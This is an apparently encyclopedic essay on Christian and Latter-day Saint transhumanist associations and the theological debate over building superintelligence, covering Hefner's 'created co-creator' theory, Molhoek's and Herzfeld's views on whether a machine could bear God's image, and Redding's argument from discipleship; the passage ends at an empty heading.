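# Christian and Mormon transhumanist theologies that endorse building advanced AI

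## The two associations and the case for never building superintelligence

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to surpass present human limits in health, lifespan and intelligence. Most of its well-known advocates are secular, but a small number of Christians and Latter-day Saints hold the same view for religious reasons. They argue that God made human beings to heal, discover and create, and that technology, including advanced artificial intelligence, is one means of doing so. Many of their fellow believers disagree, most sharply over superintelligence, meaning an AI or other mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some of the religious objections imply that nobody should ever build one.

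The dispute draws on two theological ideas, the image of God and theosis. The first chapter of Genesis says that God made humans in the image of God (in Latin, *imago Dei*). Theologians have never agreed on what this likeness is. Some read it as a capacity such as reason, others as the task of caring for the world on God's behalf, and others as a relationship with God. *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* treats the doctrine as the traditional Christian account of what sets humans apart, which is why a machine that reasons better than people is a theological problem as well as a practical one. Theosis means becoming like God or sharing in God's life. Eastern Orthodox Christians have taught it for centuries while insisting that God and everything God made differ in kind, not in degree (the Creator-creature distinction). Latter-day Saints call it exaltation and teach that it includes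 becoming gods.

### Two small associations

Lincoln Cannon, a software engineer with a degree in philosophy, founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association with a handful of others in 2006. Cannon's *Brief History of the Mormon Transhumanist Association* (2017) dates the founding to 3 March and counts 14 members when the group adopted its constitution that May. The founders included the Transhumanist Declaration, a secular statement of principles, and their own Mormon affirmation in the constitution. Membership passed 100 in 2010 and was 631 in 2016, when Cannon handed over the presidency. The association's *About Us* page now lists 1,268 members. The group is tiny compared with a church that has millions of members, but *Religious Transhumanism as a New Religious Movement* (2024) ranks it as the largest and longest-running religious transhumanist movement.

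The Mormon Transhumanist Association has no official tie to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as an independent nonprofit that does not speak for the Church, and adds that the Church has no official position on transhumanism. Most of the association's members come from a Mormon background, and many practise the faith. Church leaders have asked Church members to move away from the word "Mormon", but the association keeps it, partly because several denominations descend from the Book of Mormon, which Joseph Smith published in 1830.

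The Christian Transhumanist Association came together more slowly. Micah Redding, a software developer, posted a call for interest in July 2013, and 24 other people signed it. According to the association's own history, the state of Tennessee recognised it on 15 May 2014, about 14 people joined as founding members during a drive in February 2015, and it gained federal tax-exempt status that December. The history gives no later membership total, and a current figure would be hard to interpret because free members simply join an email list, while voting members pay. This association too is independent of any church. In its *Transformative Theology*, its leaders call it "an association, not a denomination" and present it as a renewal movement within Christianity whose claims believers should test against Scripture, creed and tradition.

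The two associations have overlapping leadership. Cannon signed Redding's call in 2013, became a founding member of the Christian Transhumanist Association in 2015 and joined its board in 2016. The association's *The Leadership Team* lists him as a founder of both bodies. Blaire Ostler, whom the Mormon association appointed chief executive in 2016, sat on the Christian association's board from 2019 to 2021. An argument that appears in both associations may well have a single origin, so its repetition is weak evidence that Christians at large find it convincing.

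Mormon transhumanists hold that spirit is matter, that God has a body, and that humans are literally God's children and can grow into beings of the same kind. Most other Christians reject all of these beliefs, and the Christian Transhumanist Association does not ask them to accept them. Its leaders are also more guarded about AI. They want Christians to "build, guide, and govern" AI systems, but they disclaim blanket accelerationism and expect members to differ over regulation and the risk to human survival. The association's home page reflects this caution in its headline, *AI could remake the world—or end it*. The Mormon association's leaders go further and describe work on AI, genetic engineering and life extension as answering a divine mandate, which is a stronger claim than that such work is permitted.

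Both groups can point to precursors. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Frequently Asked Questions* traces the word "transhumanism" to Dante, who around 1320 coined the Italian verb *trasumanar*, to pass beyond the human. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Russian Orthodox thinker, taught that humanity should use science to raise its dead and travel into space. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, sought to reconcile evolution with Christianity and befriended the biologist Julian Huxley, who adopted the term in 1957 for a philosophy of humanity's continuing transformation. The link to Dante is the weakest, because he was describing what heaven did to him rather than something people could build.

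### The religious case against building

Russell Moore, then head of the Southern Baptist Convention's ethics commission, was an early opponent of Christian transhumanism. Ashcraft reports in *‘Christian transhumanist’ engages scientists about the future* that Moore compared Christian transhumanists to "a carnivorous vegan society". He objected that Scripture already teaches how to transcend death, and that technology is not the way. Religious writers draw on four arguments against superintelligence in particular.

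- Making a mind greater than the human one usurps a role that belongs to God. Christianity Today's *How Artificial Super-Intelligence Is Today’s Tower of Babel* (2020) framed the worry as a question about hubris, and about humans displaying their independence from their Creator.
- Such a mind would degrade or displace the creatures who bear God's image. Even Philip Hefner's friendly description of humans as "created co-creators", who take a free part in God's continuing creation, could cost them their uniqueness if machines joined in the creating, according to *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?*
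- Building it is idolatry, because people would seek from a thing of their own making the certainty and rescue that only God can give. Christianity Today's *The Silicon Calf* (2025) likens the hope to Israel's golden calf.
- Fallen humans, whose judgement and will sin has damaged, cannot be trusted with so much power. The Adventist Trans-European Division's *God, Humanity and AI* lists what they might do with it, from state surveillance to corporate hoarding of wealth.

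If engineers could show beyond reasonable doubt that a superintelligence would harm nobody, the proof would affect these arguments differently. People who object to usurpation would have as much reason to object as before, because they think building the machine is itself wrong. The idolatry objection would also remain, since people could still make an idol of a perfectly safe machine. The argument from displacement would weaken somewhat, since a harmless machine need not push anyone aside, although it might still make human reasoning look second-rate. Only the worry about fallen humans depends heavily on what builders and owners would do, and an objector can reply that a proof about the machine would not show how its owners would behave.

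A religious critic can therefore conclude either that superintelligence should never be built, however safe it is made (permanent renunciation), or that it should not be built until stated conditions are met (a conditional moratorium). The arguments from usurpation and idolatry point toward permanent renunciation, but most of the believers who use them settle for something closer to a moratorium.

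### How many believers say "never"

Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and Orthodox Christian, comes closest to saying plainly, on religious grounds, that superintelligence should never be built. *The Machine, AI, and Transhumanism* (Muehlenberg, 2026) quotes his book *Against the Machine*, published in September 2025, which argues that people who have lost interest in God still hunger for the transcendent and so "must create a faith appropriate to the times". Kingsnorth thinks AI developers are supplying the object of that faith. "We're trying to create God," he told Freddie Sayers on the day the book came out, in an interview published as *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?* (2025). He also said, "I'm not going to ever use an AI." He called bombing data centres a good idea if they were developing superhuman AI, but then doubted that it would achieve much, since someone would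 build more. He doesn't name any safeguard in the interview that would change his mind.

His "never" is nonetheless a personal vow rather than a rule for humanity. In an earlier essay, *Rage Against the Machine*, Kingsnorth described resistance as "drawing a line, and saying: no further", but left each reader to decide where to draw it. He recommended ascesis, the Christian practice of self-denial, in a milder form that limits the use of devices and a severe one that gives them up altogether. He predicted that a general halt to AI development would never happen. A reader can fairly infer that he thinks nobody should build a superintelligence under any conditions, because it would still be an attempt to make God. But Kingsnorth neither states this universal rule nor defends it against a case in which the machine is safe and serves the sick.

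Other Christian critics don't go nearly as far as Kingsnorth. Ian Harber, who reviewed the book in Mere Orthodoxy's *Life with the Machines*, shared much of his unease about modern technology but argued against blanket bans because "AI" covers too many different tools and purposes. *The Silicon Calf* ends by calling on Christians to engage with technology rightly and without idolatry, which assumes that they can. Catholic World Report's *The Artificial God* (2025) presents AI as a god made by humans, a grave charge that may apply more to worshipping AI than to the technology itself. The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?* notes that Pope Leo XIV, in his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, denied that AI is "inherently evil".

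Religious leaders who have acted together have asked that superintelligence not be built until certain conditions are met. On 22 October 2025, more than 800 public figures signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. Its statement has since passed 71,000 signatures. The signatories ask for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" at least until scientists broadly agree that it will be developed safely and kept under control, and the public firmly supports building it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names three religious figures among them: Walter Kim, president of the National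 Association of Evangelicals; Johnnie Moore, another American evangelical leader; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI.

Kim objected to a race "without clear and morally informed parameters" and praised the technology's potential to relieve suffering. Moore was harsher, calling it "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" to create superintelligent machines, and also "completely unnecessary" because narrower tools could cure diseases. In the same comment, Moore directed the objection at machines "that nobody knows how to control", a description that could stop being true if someone discovered how to control them. The objection therefore may not be a permanent refusal, though the word "immoral" alone might support one.

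Benanti's fuller account is the most instructive because it combines absolute prohibitions with a conditional demand. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he insists that AI must remain a tool and never become a master, and that machines must never hold rights or make lethal decisions. But his conditions for building superintelligence are the same as those of the Statement's signatories, a verified scientific consensus on safety and clear public consent. His absolute prohibitions concern what a machine may become or do, and they would rule out building superintelligence only if it could not, by its nature, remain a tool.

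Kim and Moore signed a second document that week, a joint statement by Christian and Jewish leaders meeting in Rome. Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) dates the signing to 22 October, while Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* puts it a day later. Kristine Torjesen, president of the faith-and-science organisation BioLogos, and Rabbi David Bashevkin also signed. The signatories pledged not to idolise AI "no matter its achievements", and they drew a red line against developing superintelligence until people agree that it is safe, controllable and wanted by the public. They evidently saw no conflict between the fear of idolatry and a conditional moratorium.

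Few first-hand religious texts defend permanent renunciation outright. The position still deserves an answer, because several common religious premises lead to it if followed to their conclusion. A believer who says that making a superior mind usurps God's role, but agrees to building one once scientists and voters consent, should explain how that consent removes the offence.

### What it would take to defeat "never"

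Permanent renunciation is the claim that building superintelligence is wrong in all possible circumstances, regardless of who builds it, what they know, which safeguards hold and who has agreed. To refute it, an opponent needs only one case in which building would be permissible. The opponent may stipulate that the machine in that case is safe, since permanent renunciation by definition applies whatever safety is achieved. The argument from human fallenness needs a more careful reply, because anyone who holds it may deny that sinful people could ever bring such a case about. A good reply therefore has to describe builders and institutions that could exist, not just imaginable ones.

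A duty to build is far harder to establish. It means that people would do wrong by holding back in the circumstances they actually face. One possible case in which building is permissible does not show that it is permissible now, let alone required. The advocate of a duty must also show that God wants the good that superintelligence would bring, that no safer tool would serve (which Moore denied), that the builders may expose everyone else to the risk, and that waiting would be worse than going ahead.

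The case for a conditional moratorium can stand even if the case for never building superintelligence fails. The *Statement on Superintelligence* says that the prohibition should stay unless certain conditions are met, but not that building would be right once they are. Someone who thinks superintelligence should never be built could therefore sign it in good conscience, and so could a Christian transhumanist who hopes to build it later. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, denied that the proposal was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

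An internal rebuttal to a religious opponent can use only premises that the opponent's own tradition accepts. An argument from exaltation might persuade a Latter-day Saint but not a Baptist, who denies that creatures can become gods. A more widely accepted premise could be used with more opponents. The leaders who met in Rome provided one when they affirmed in writing that people have a "capacity to co-create with the Divine".

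## Humans as created co-creators

The idea that people create alongside God is older than the Rome statement. Its most developed version comes from Philip Hefner, a Lutheran pastor and theologian. According to *Remembering Philip Hefner (1932–2024)* (Turk, 2024), Hefner joined the Lutheran School of Theology at Chicago in 1967 and stayed for the rest of his career. He coined the term "created co-creator" in the early 1980s, while writing about creation for a two-volume theology textbook. He developed it into a full theory in *The Human Factor* (1993) and applied it to AI in 2022.

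Hefner's theory is useful to Christians who want to defend advanced AI because they can accept it without adopting much that is foreign to their tradition. It starts from the image of God and keeps the distinction between Creator and creature. If the theory holds, it gives them a reply to the charge that building AI usurps God's role. Some of Hefner's critics complain, however, that he said too little about what co-creators are obliged to do.

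### Dependent creatures who cannot avoid creating

Hefner's core claim in *Theology's Truth and Scientific Formulation* (1988) is that Homo sapiens is God's created co-creator, whose purpose is to stretch and enable nature so that it can take part freely in God's purposes. By "stretching" he meant taking evolution in new directions. Natural selection shaped living things for billions of years before it produced a species that could make choices about the outcome. Hefner saw human freedom as nature's way of reaching for something new.

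The word "created" covers everything people did not choose about themselves, such as their genes, their parents and the planet they live on. A secular reader can take it to mean that evolution produced humans, and a believer adds that God worked through evolution. Hefner wanted both readers to be able to use the term. He also meant it as a limit, since only God creates from nothing, while people rework what they have received and depend on God in doing so.

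"Co-creator" refers to human freedom, which Hefner understood as a condition people cannot escape. Peterson (2004), in *The Created Co-Creator*, explains the apparent paradox that humans are "determined to be free": their genes give them no fixed pattern of behaviour, so they have to make decisions to survive. Hefner set aside the question of whether the laws of physics fix those decisions in advance, because the answer would not help anyone decide how to act.

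Hefner took his account of human nature from Ralph Burhoe, who described genes and culture as evolving together and living in symbiosis. Culture cannot outlast the genes that build human brains, but it can lead people to do things that genes alone would not, such as making sacrifices for strangers. Hefner saw Jesus as the model of this. Following the biblical scholar Gerd Theissen, he read Jesus's teaching of love across all boundaries as a proposal for the next stage of cultural evolution, which many people at the time wrongly thought would lead to extinction.

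In Hefner's account, technology is part of culture and therefore part of nature. He argued that all life on Earth now depends on things that people have decided and made. He rejected any theory that separates humans from technology, technology from evolution, or God's purposes from either. A Christian who agrees with him cannot object to a machine merely because it is artificial.

Hefner expected co-creators to make mistakes, because people lack the sureness of instinct and cannot know for certain which direction God's purposes require. He counted this uncertainty as part of original sin, and in his view it taints whatever people make. Their work can even become "demonic", the theologian Paul Tillich's term for something good that turns against itself.

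### A theology in the form of a research programme

Hefner wanted theology to explain human experience to people outside the church, so he thought it should accept some of the discipline of science. The philosopher Karl Popper had argued that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that observations could prove it wrong. Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, refined this by arguing that when one result contradicts a large theory, scientists protect the theory's "hard core" by adjusting a belt of auxiliary hypotheses around it. He thought the whole programme was worth keeping only while it kept producing new knowledge.

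Hefner put God and the claim about the created co-creator in the hard core. In 1988 he surrounded it with five auxiliary hypotheses:

- Humans are a symbiosis of genes and culture.
- Technological civilisation grew out of culture, and all life on Earth now depends on it.
- Evolution before humans was the means of producing a free creature.
- Freedom arose within nature and serves to stretch it.
- Classical Christian doctrines, including creation, sin and forgiveness, belong within this picture and gain new meaning from it.

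Scientists can test only some of these hypotheses. Dairy farming spread the gene variants that let adults digest milk, which is good evidence that culture and genes shape each other. The changing climate supports the claim about technological civilisation. But no observation could show that evolution had the purpose of producing freedom. *The Human Factor* lengthened the list to nine hypotheses, and scientific evidence could count against only about three of them. One of the untestable ones, that people need a standard of what is "wholesome" to govern their treatment of nature, matters a good deal for AI.

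Hefner named evil as the greatest potential falsifier of his theory, since so much suffering seems to count against a good purpose behind evolution. Yet he placed the problem of evil in the theory's hard core, which Lakatos's rules protect from refutation, and conceded that belief and disbelief in the final triumph of goodness are equally reasonable. The concession is honest, but it shields the theory from the evidence most likely to refute it. In later work he stopped using the language of falsification altogether. His theory is better judged as an interpretation of human nature that fits with biology than as a finding biology has confirmed.

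### From tools to machines that create

Ted Peters, a theologian at Pacific Lutheran Theological Seminary, turned Hefner's description of humanity into a call to act. In *Techno-Secularism, Religion, and the Created Co-Creator*, Peters (2005) urged believers not to leave science and technology to secular culture, but to use both to serve God's promised new creation, the world without weeping or pain that Isaiah and Revelation describe. Peters argued that the God of the Bible makes new things and promises more of them, so creativity is part of bearing God's image. Because technology is one of the main ways people create, he concluded that making it is "a divine mandate".

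Peters supports the mandate with the parable of the Good Samaritan. Two travellers pass an injured man without helping, but the Samaritan, who has no hospital to take him to, pays an innkeeper to nurse him. Peters uses the parable to criticize anyone who treats warnings about technology as a reason not to help. He saw this tendency in the bioethicist Leon Kass, whose respect for natural limits he thought came close to an ethic of doing nothing about suffering.

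This is a good argument for a duty to relieve suffering inventively, but it does not show which inventions to use. The Samaritan, for example, used an inn that already existed. Someone who thinks narrow medical tools would be enough can accept Peters's whole argument and still decline to build a superintelligence. Peters also insisted that human inventions only anticipate God's new creation and must not be confused with it, and he later applied this warning more strongly to AI.

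Hefner (2022) himself extended the concept of the created co-creator to AI in *Human Becoming in an Age of Science, Technology, and Faith*. He argued that the more perfectly robots serve human needs, the better they will interact with people and the more like people they will become. Eventually they will function as humans do, and "the human-created co-creator will have created its own co-creator". He compared this to humans' relationship with God, in which people become more godlike the more perfectly they serve God's purposes.

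In both cases Hefner was talking about function. When Peters interviewed him for Patheos' *Creating an AI Co-Creator?* (2023), Hefner said that it was simpler to ask whether robots function like humans than whether they are human. He pointed out that a dog that fetches a beer from the fridge performs a human task but is still a dog.

His first step is weaker than it looks, because usefulness to humans leads to co-creators only if people want machines that take over the whole range of human work. Companion robots may have to become more like people to serve them better, but a medical scanner can improve for decades without acquiring anything like a personality.

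Hefner also wrote of a "threshold". He held that once people have begun to create in their own image, there is no question of stopping, and they can only take care to do it "thoughtfully and soberly". Emmanuel (2023), reviewing *Human Becoming in an Age of Science, Technology, and Faith*, objects that this condition is open to divergent interpretations. A more basic problem is that even if nobody can stop a development, it does not follow that anyone may join in. Kingsnorth also expects no general halt to AI, but he concludes that Christians should resist it.

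Hefner was not an enthusiast either. He told Peters that AI systems created without evil intent could still end up killing people, perhaps as drones, and that their creators might share the blame. His late work supports permitting AI development, but with a warning, and gives no reason to hurry it.

### Whether a machine could bear God's image

Hefner's claim that humans could make another co-creator raises the question of what kind of being it would be. Molhoek (2022), in *The scope of human creative action*, asks whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could learn and reason across subjects at least as well as people do, would bear God's image or only "the image of humanity". His answer depends first on what "co-" means. Peters thinks people create nothing wholly new. Peterson reads Hefner as making a stronger claim, that humans are partners with God and the future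 has no blueprint. He contrasts this with the safer word "sub-creator", which J. R. R. Tolkien used for writers of fantasy.

Molhoek uses Lego to illustrate the difference between a sub-creator and a true co-creator. A sub-creator can build many things, but only from the bricks in the box, whereas a co-creator can add paper or modelling clay. However, people do not make paper or clay from nothing either, so the comparison shows only that some makers have more materials than others. It does not explain how human creating could differ in kind from rearranging what already exists.

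He then goes through the main theories of what the image of God is. The answers vary widely.

| Where the likeness to God lies | Would an AGI have it? |
|---|---|
| In a capacity such as reason | Yes, if it reasons as people do |
| In the task of caring for creation | Possibly, but less surely if people built it for purposes of their own |
| In relationship with God and others | Unclear, since it may lack emotions |
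| In creative action, as Hefner holds | Yes |
| In knowing good from evil | Possibly, though it may inherit human moral confusion |
| In what humanity will become in the new creation | No, if it remains distinct from humanity |
| In God's free choice of one species | Only if God chose it, which Molhoek thinks unlikely |

Several of the favourable answers come partly from Molhoek's definition of AGI. He assumes a "robust" AGI with the full range of human functions, including morality, and such a machine would pass most tests of humanity. But a superintelligence could far outdo people at science and engineering while having no moral life or relationships. It would then qualify on the first row of the table, perhaps on the fourth, and on few of the others.

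He also argues that if people are full partners in creation, an AGI would share its makers' capacity to create new things, their urge to reach beyond themselves and their moral ambiguity. As an example of this moral ambiguity, he notes that current algorithms meant to remove human bias still carry their programmers' unconscious bias. He concludes that, on Hefner's model, an AGI would bear God's image as well as humanity's, because the likeness consists in creative action.

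This would change the argument about displacement, because a machine that bears God's image is hard to dismiss as an idol or an intruder. Molhoek wants Christians to uphold its dignity. But if God gives the image by choosing a species, as in the last row of the table, God could choose AGI instead of modern humans, which is what the objectors fear. A machine with dignity would also be hard to reconcile with Benanti's rule that AI must remain a tool and never hold rights. A Christian could reasonably conclude that people should build capable tools but nothing that might bear the image.

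Molhoek takes the first three rows of the table from a scheme by Noreen Herzfeld, a computer scientist and theologian. *Co-creator or Co-creator?* (Herzfeld 2005) is subtitled "The Problem with Artificial Intelligence", and her scheme helps to show where a problem could lie. For the Swiss theologian Karl Barth, the likeness to God is a relationship, in which people face God and one another as an "I" faces a "Thou". If Barth is right, the ability to make things does not make people like God, and a machine would not become like God by inventing. Hefner's defenders can answer that the "co-" in "co-creator" already describes a relationship, since nobody co-operates alone. That answer supports his account of humans better than his account of robots, because it leaves open whether a machine could co-operate with God.

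### Objections to the "co-"

The most common religious complaint is that calling people "co-creators" puts them on God's level. The theologian Vítor Westhelle objected that the term sets human work beside a kind of creating that the Hebrew Bible reserves for God. Kwakye (2020), in *Created Co-creator, a Theory of Human Becoming*, replies that Hefner's idea corresponds to a humbler text, Genesis 2:15, where God puts the first man in a garden to work it and look after it. Hefner himself, quoted by Molhoek, replied that creatures are not God's equals and that all their co-creating "falls short". He added that denying people any capacity for good creative work denies what God made them to be.

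Peters applied the same reasoning to AI in the Patheos article. People who built a machine more creative than themselves would still be transforming what already exists, so "the true God is at no risk of losing any uniqueness". This answers the charge of usurpation with a premise that nearly all traditional Christians accept, that God alone creates from nothing. The argument works best with the modest meaning of "co-". Peterson's view that humans are real partners, as responsible for creation as God is, allows them more freedom to build but also strengthens the charge of usurpation.

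Others find the theory too cheerful. The theologian Langdon Gilkey suspected it was the nineteenth-century faith in progress in disguise, and argued that Hefner blamed selfishness on genes and credited culture with goodness. Peterson thinks Gilkey misread Hefner. Hefner relied on scientists who do talk that way, but he said plainly that culture produces evil too. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston denounced the idea in a lecture as a threat to the environment. Peterson again defends Hefner, who knew that human changes to nature could be disastrous but denied that change is bad in itself. Peterson himself complains that Hefner was "largely silent" about what a wholesome future would be.

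Kwakye adds that optimism about technology belongs to transhumanism, which looks for salvation in human ability and does not regard God as the source of creation. This description fits most secular transhumanists but not the Christian Transhumanist Association, whose members can accept everything Hefner says about dependence on God and still want to surpass present human limits.

### Reception in Hefner's own church

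*Created Co-Creator in the Perspective of Church and Ethics* (Willer, 2004) gives a rare account of how ordinary believers receive the idea. Willer sorted responses within the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America (ELCA), Hefner's church, into "great idea", "bad idea" and "vital idea, but needs revision". He drew on a student project that asked 35 members in the state of Washington whether humans are co-creators with God. Most agreed, and the reason they gave most often was that people have children. Fourteen reacted negatively, most often objecting that humans cannot create out of nothing. Willer warned that the sample was not scientific, but the answers suggest that even churchgoers who accept the idea may not be thinking of technology.

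He also noticed that scholars, church staff and lay people all tended to shorten the phrase to "co-creator", dropping "created", the word that expresses dependence. One alternative, "co-creating creatures", would be harder to shorten.

Willer's more serious criticism is ethical. At a church consultation on cloning, Hefner's theory implied that cloning is a quintessentially human act, and many participants took this as approval. Willer replied that the theory describes what people are and does not imply that they should do everything they can. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Building intelligent machines expresses human nature, but so does building weapons, so this is no reason to build a particular machine.

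Willer thought Hefner lacked an account of obligation. Hefner said that the future of nature is valuable, but he did not tell secular readers why they must care for it. With Christians, he could appeal to their response to God and to the example of Jesus. Willer proposed to fill the gap with the work of the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that all living things have purposes, that having purposes is good in itself, and that human power now makes people responsible for the future of life. Jonas modeled this responsibility on a parent's responsibility for a newborn. His ethics includes a strong rule of precaution, which Willer states as an obligation to prevent actions that nobody can show to be safe for the future. Applied to superintelligence, that rule would amount to a moratorium on building it until someone could show this to be safe.

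The ELCA has no settled teaching on AI. It notes that ELCA (2026), a paper on the theological foundations for thinking about AI, introduces no new social teaching and is not the church's final word. The paper describes the church's general approach to new developments as critical engagement. The church asks how well they meet the needs of the neighbour, especially the vulnerable, rather than automatically avoiding, affirming or rejecting them. The paper also warns that sin can enter people's dealings with AI through complacency, resignation or fatalism. This warning poses a difficulty for Hefner's claim that there is no question of stopping once people cross the threshold.

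The ELCA has mainly tried to influence companies. An ELCA issue paper acknowledges the benefits of AI but urges caution and oversight. According to the ELCA's *Making an “Issue” Out of AI*, the church uses such papers in talks with companies, and Portico, which manages its pension investments, can file a shareholder resolution if the talks fail. Some members want the church to do more, including Halverson (2026), a New Jersey pastor who drafted a resolution asking it to develop a social message on AI. A workshop handout by Willer (2026) listed a policy for the churchwide office as due in July.

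### Applying the test of wholesomeness

In *The Human Factor*, Hefner argued that co-creators should bring about "the future that is most wholesome for the nature that has birthed us". Nature here includes the human genetic inheritance, the whole human community and the ecosystems to which people belong. He expected people to decide by consensus what counts as wholesome and to check their choices by looking for observable benefits.

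Suppose a clinic wants to use a narrow AI system that examines photographs of the retina for early damage from diabetes. Patients who would have gone blind keep their sight. The drawbacks are some electricity use, some false alarms and perhaps some work for specialists. The clinic can measure all of these, compare the results with those of human examiners and withdraw the system if it does badly. Hefner's standard supports using it, and Peters's parable makes refusal hard to justify where no specialist is available. Few people would hesitate over this case, but it still raises a question. Hefner observed that treating diabetes successfully affects the human gene pool, and his standard leaves open how much weight a slight genetic change should have against a living patient's eyesight.

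Suppose that engineers can build a superintelligence that stays under control, harms nobody, cures most diseases and repairs damaged ecosystems. Hefner's standard does not support the objection that such a machine would be unnatural, or that people should not make anything so powerful. If the benefits are real, the standard counts in favour of building it. By the same standard, it would be wrong to build a machine that enriched its owners while ruining the land or the poor.

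Beyond that, the standard is much less helpful. The retinal system raises few conflicts between parts of nature. A superintelligence with power over farming, energy and medicine would raise them constantly, and Hefner did not say whether human comfort or the survival of other species matters more. His method of checking also suits a superintelligence poorly. A clinic can try a tool and stop using it, but people might have no second chance with a superintelligence, and a machine that argues better than any human could shape the consensus by which people are supposed to judge it. The builders would therefore need to know before they began that the outcome would be wholesome, and Hefner gives them no way to find out.

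Hefner thought that people exist to co-create. A superintelligence that made all the important discoveries and decisions might leave nature flourishing and people better off but with nothing important to create. Because Hefner counted technology as part of nature, he could not easily dismiss this future as unnatural. A Christian who accepts Hefner's premises and believes that every superintelligence would have this effect has a reason never to build one. To answer this objection, a defender of building superintelligence would have to describe one that leaves people with real creative work and explain what would keep it that way.

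## The Christian Transhumanist Association's case for technology as discipleship

The Christian Transhumanist Association begins with human obligations, which Hefner's critics said were missing from his account of human nature. Its leaders base their case on discipleship, the practice of following Jesus's teaching and example, and present technology as one way of doing what he commanded. Micah Redding, the executive director, accepts Hefner's account, but he told Peters in an interview for Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 4. Evangelical?* (2023) that bearing God's image is "not just about our ability, but also our responsibility".

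The association argues from a command, and makes a good case that Christians have a duty to use technology for other people's benefit. It says much less about why that duty would include building a superintelligence.

### The five clauses of the Affirmation

The Christian Transhumanist Association sets out its shared beliefs in the five clauses of *The Christian Transhumanist Affirmation*. The association's leaders spent several months drafting the text and consulted academic theologians. When the association published it, it called the text a "living document" and said it was not aiming for "legalistic agreement", so members may read the clauses differently.

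In the first clause, members of the Christian Transhumanist Association profess that God's mission involves transforming and renewing creation, including humanity, and that Christ calls people to take part by "working against illness, hunger, oppression, injustice, and death". Most Christians would accept this list if "death" meant only the deaths that doctors try to prevent, but the association also includes ageing. In its statement of positions, it argues that Scripture treats death as an enemy and very long life as a blessing, and cites a prophecy in Isaiah 65 that someone who dies at a hundred will seem a child.

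The first clause also assumes that human effort can advance God's plans. In working notes from 2022, the Christian Transhumanist Association listed this among the points other Christians were likely to dispute, since many expect God to bring the present world to an abrupt end. Its leaders' favourite counterexample is Noah. The association's *Transformative Theology* describes the ark as the largest piece of technology the ancient world could imagine, which God had a human build to preserve life. The story does show God working through engineering, but Noah had detailed instructions from God and was building a refuge from a flood that was coming whatever he did. Nobody has comparable instructions for a superintelligence, which will arrive only if people build it.

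The second clause commits members to seek growth in every dimension of their humanity, "spiritual, physical, emotional, mental", and at every level from the individual to the world. This could support improving human intelligence, but it gives less support to developing artificial intelligence because the clause is about human growth.

According to the third clause, science and technology express a God-given impulse to explore and are a "natural outgrowth" of being made in God's image. The fourth is guided by Jesus's two greatest commands, to love God with all one's heart, soul, mind and strength, and to love one's neighbour as oneself. The third clause gives no moral direction for the impulse to explore, which has also produced nerve gas, so the fourth has to provide it.

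The association has changed the fifth clause of its Affirmation. In the 2016 version, members believed that using technology intentionally while following Christ "will empower us to become more human". They now believe that it "can empower us to grow into our identity" as bearers of God's image. The earlier wording sounded like a prediction and drew criticism. Winyard (2020), in *Transhumanism*, complained that the Affirmation replaced theological commitments with a vague desire to "become more human" through technology. The new wording is less certain and ties the hope more clearly to a Christian doctrine.

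None of the five clauses mentions AI.

### From healing to AI

Redding usually makes his case in essays and interviews, without setting it out as a formal argument. Put in order, it has eight steps:

1. God made the material world good and intends to renew it.
2. God made humans in the image of a Creator, so people reflect God partly by making things.
3. Jesus commands his followers to love their neighbours, and calls them to share in his work of healing and feeding people.
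4. Science and technology are among the most effective ways to do this work.
5. Christians should therefore develop and use technology to heal and feed people.
6. The same love calls for technology that takes people beyond ordinary health, such as treatments that greatly extend life.
7. AI is another tool for the same work.
8. Christians should therefore help to build AI and guide its use.

The first five steps are hard for a Christian to reject. Redding points out that Christians have long built hospitals and used the printing press to spread Scripture. But his reasoning sometimes leaves out a premise. Christianity Today's *Can Anti-Aging Treatments Offer Abundant Life?* quotes him as saying that people who believe the material world is good have to engage in transforming it. If something is good, that is just as often a reason to leave it alone, so his argument also needs the belief that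 the world is damaged, which Christians do hold.

The argument moves from healing to enhancement at step 6. In *Human enhancement ethics*, the Christian Transhumanist Association defends this move by saying that medicine, education and prosthetics already extend what people can do, and that God's image is "not a fragile biological baseline". This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks altering the body would erase that image, but it doesn't show that enhancement is as urgent as healing. A neighbour dying at forty has a much stronger claim on other people's help than a healthy eighty-year-old who would like to reach 500.

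Step 7 moves from enhancement to AI, but not all the believers Redding quotes in *Why I became a Christian Transhumanist* (2015) go that far. Geoffrey Miller, a graduate student and Catholic monastic, doubts that technology will solve every problem, but says that hearing implants for deaf children and devices that help lame people walk are "good enough for me". His view needs only the first five steps. Dorothy Deasy, a design researcher, wants new tools to extend the reach of feeding, healing and teaching. Christopher Benek, a Florida pastor, goes much further and treats AI as more than a tool, suggesting that an autonomous AI could take part in Christ's redemption of the world.

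Redding wavers between saying that Christians may use advanced technology and saying that they must. He writes that artificial intelligence, space exploration and radical life extension are "all up for consideration", but in the same sentence he calls them "the precise tools needed for achieving the Christian mission". He comes closest to justifying the second description when he compares them to literacy and printing in the Reformation. Protestants wanted believers to rely on Scripture, so literacy and printing became part of their religious work. People cannot check a preacher against the Bible if they cannot read it. Redding does not identify any Christian practice that needs a superintelligence in this way.

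He also told Peters that humans are the only species on the planet able to deflect a killer asteroid, and that Genesis 1 puts them here to do that kind of thing. This is a good example of technology protecting every neighbour at once, but it too fails to show a need for superintelligence, since NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid without one in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it.

### The missing premise

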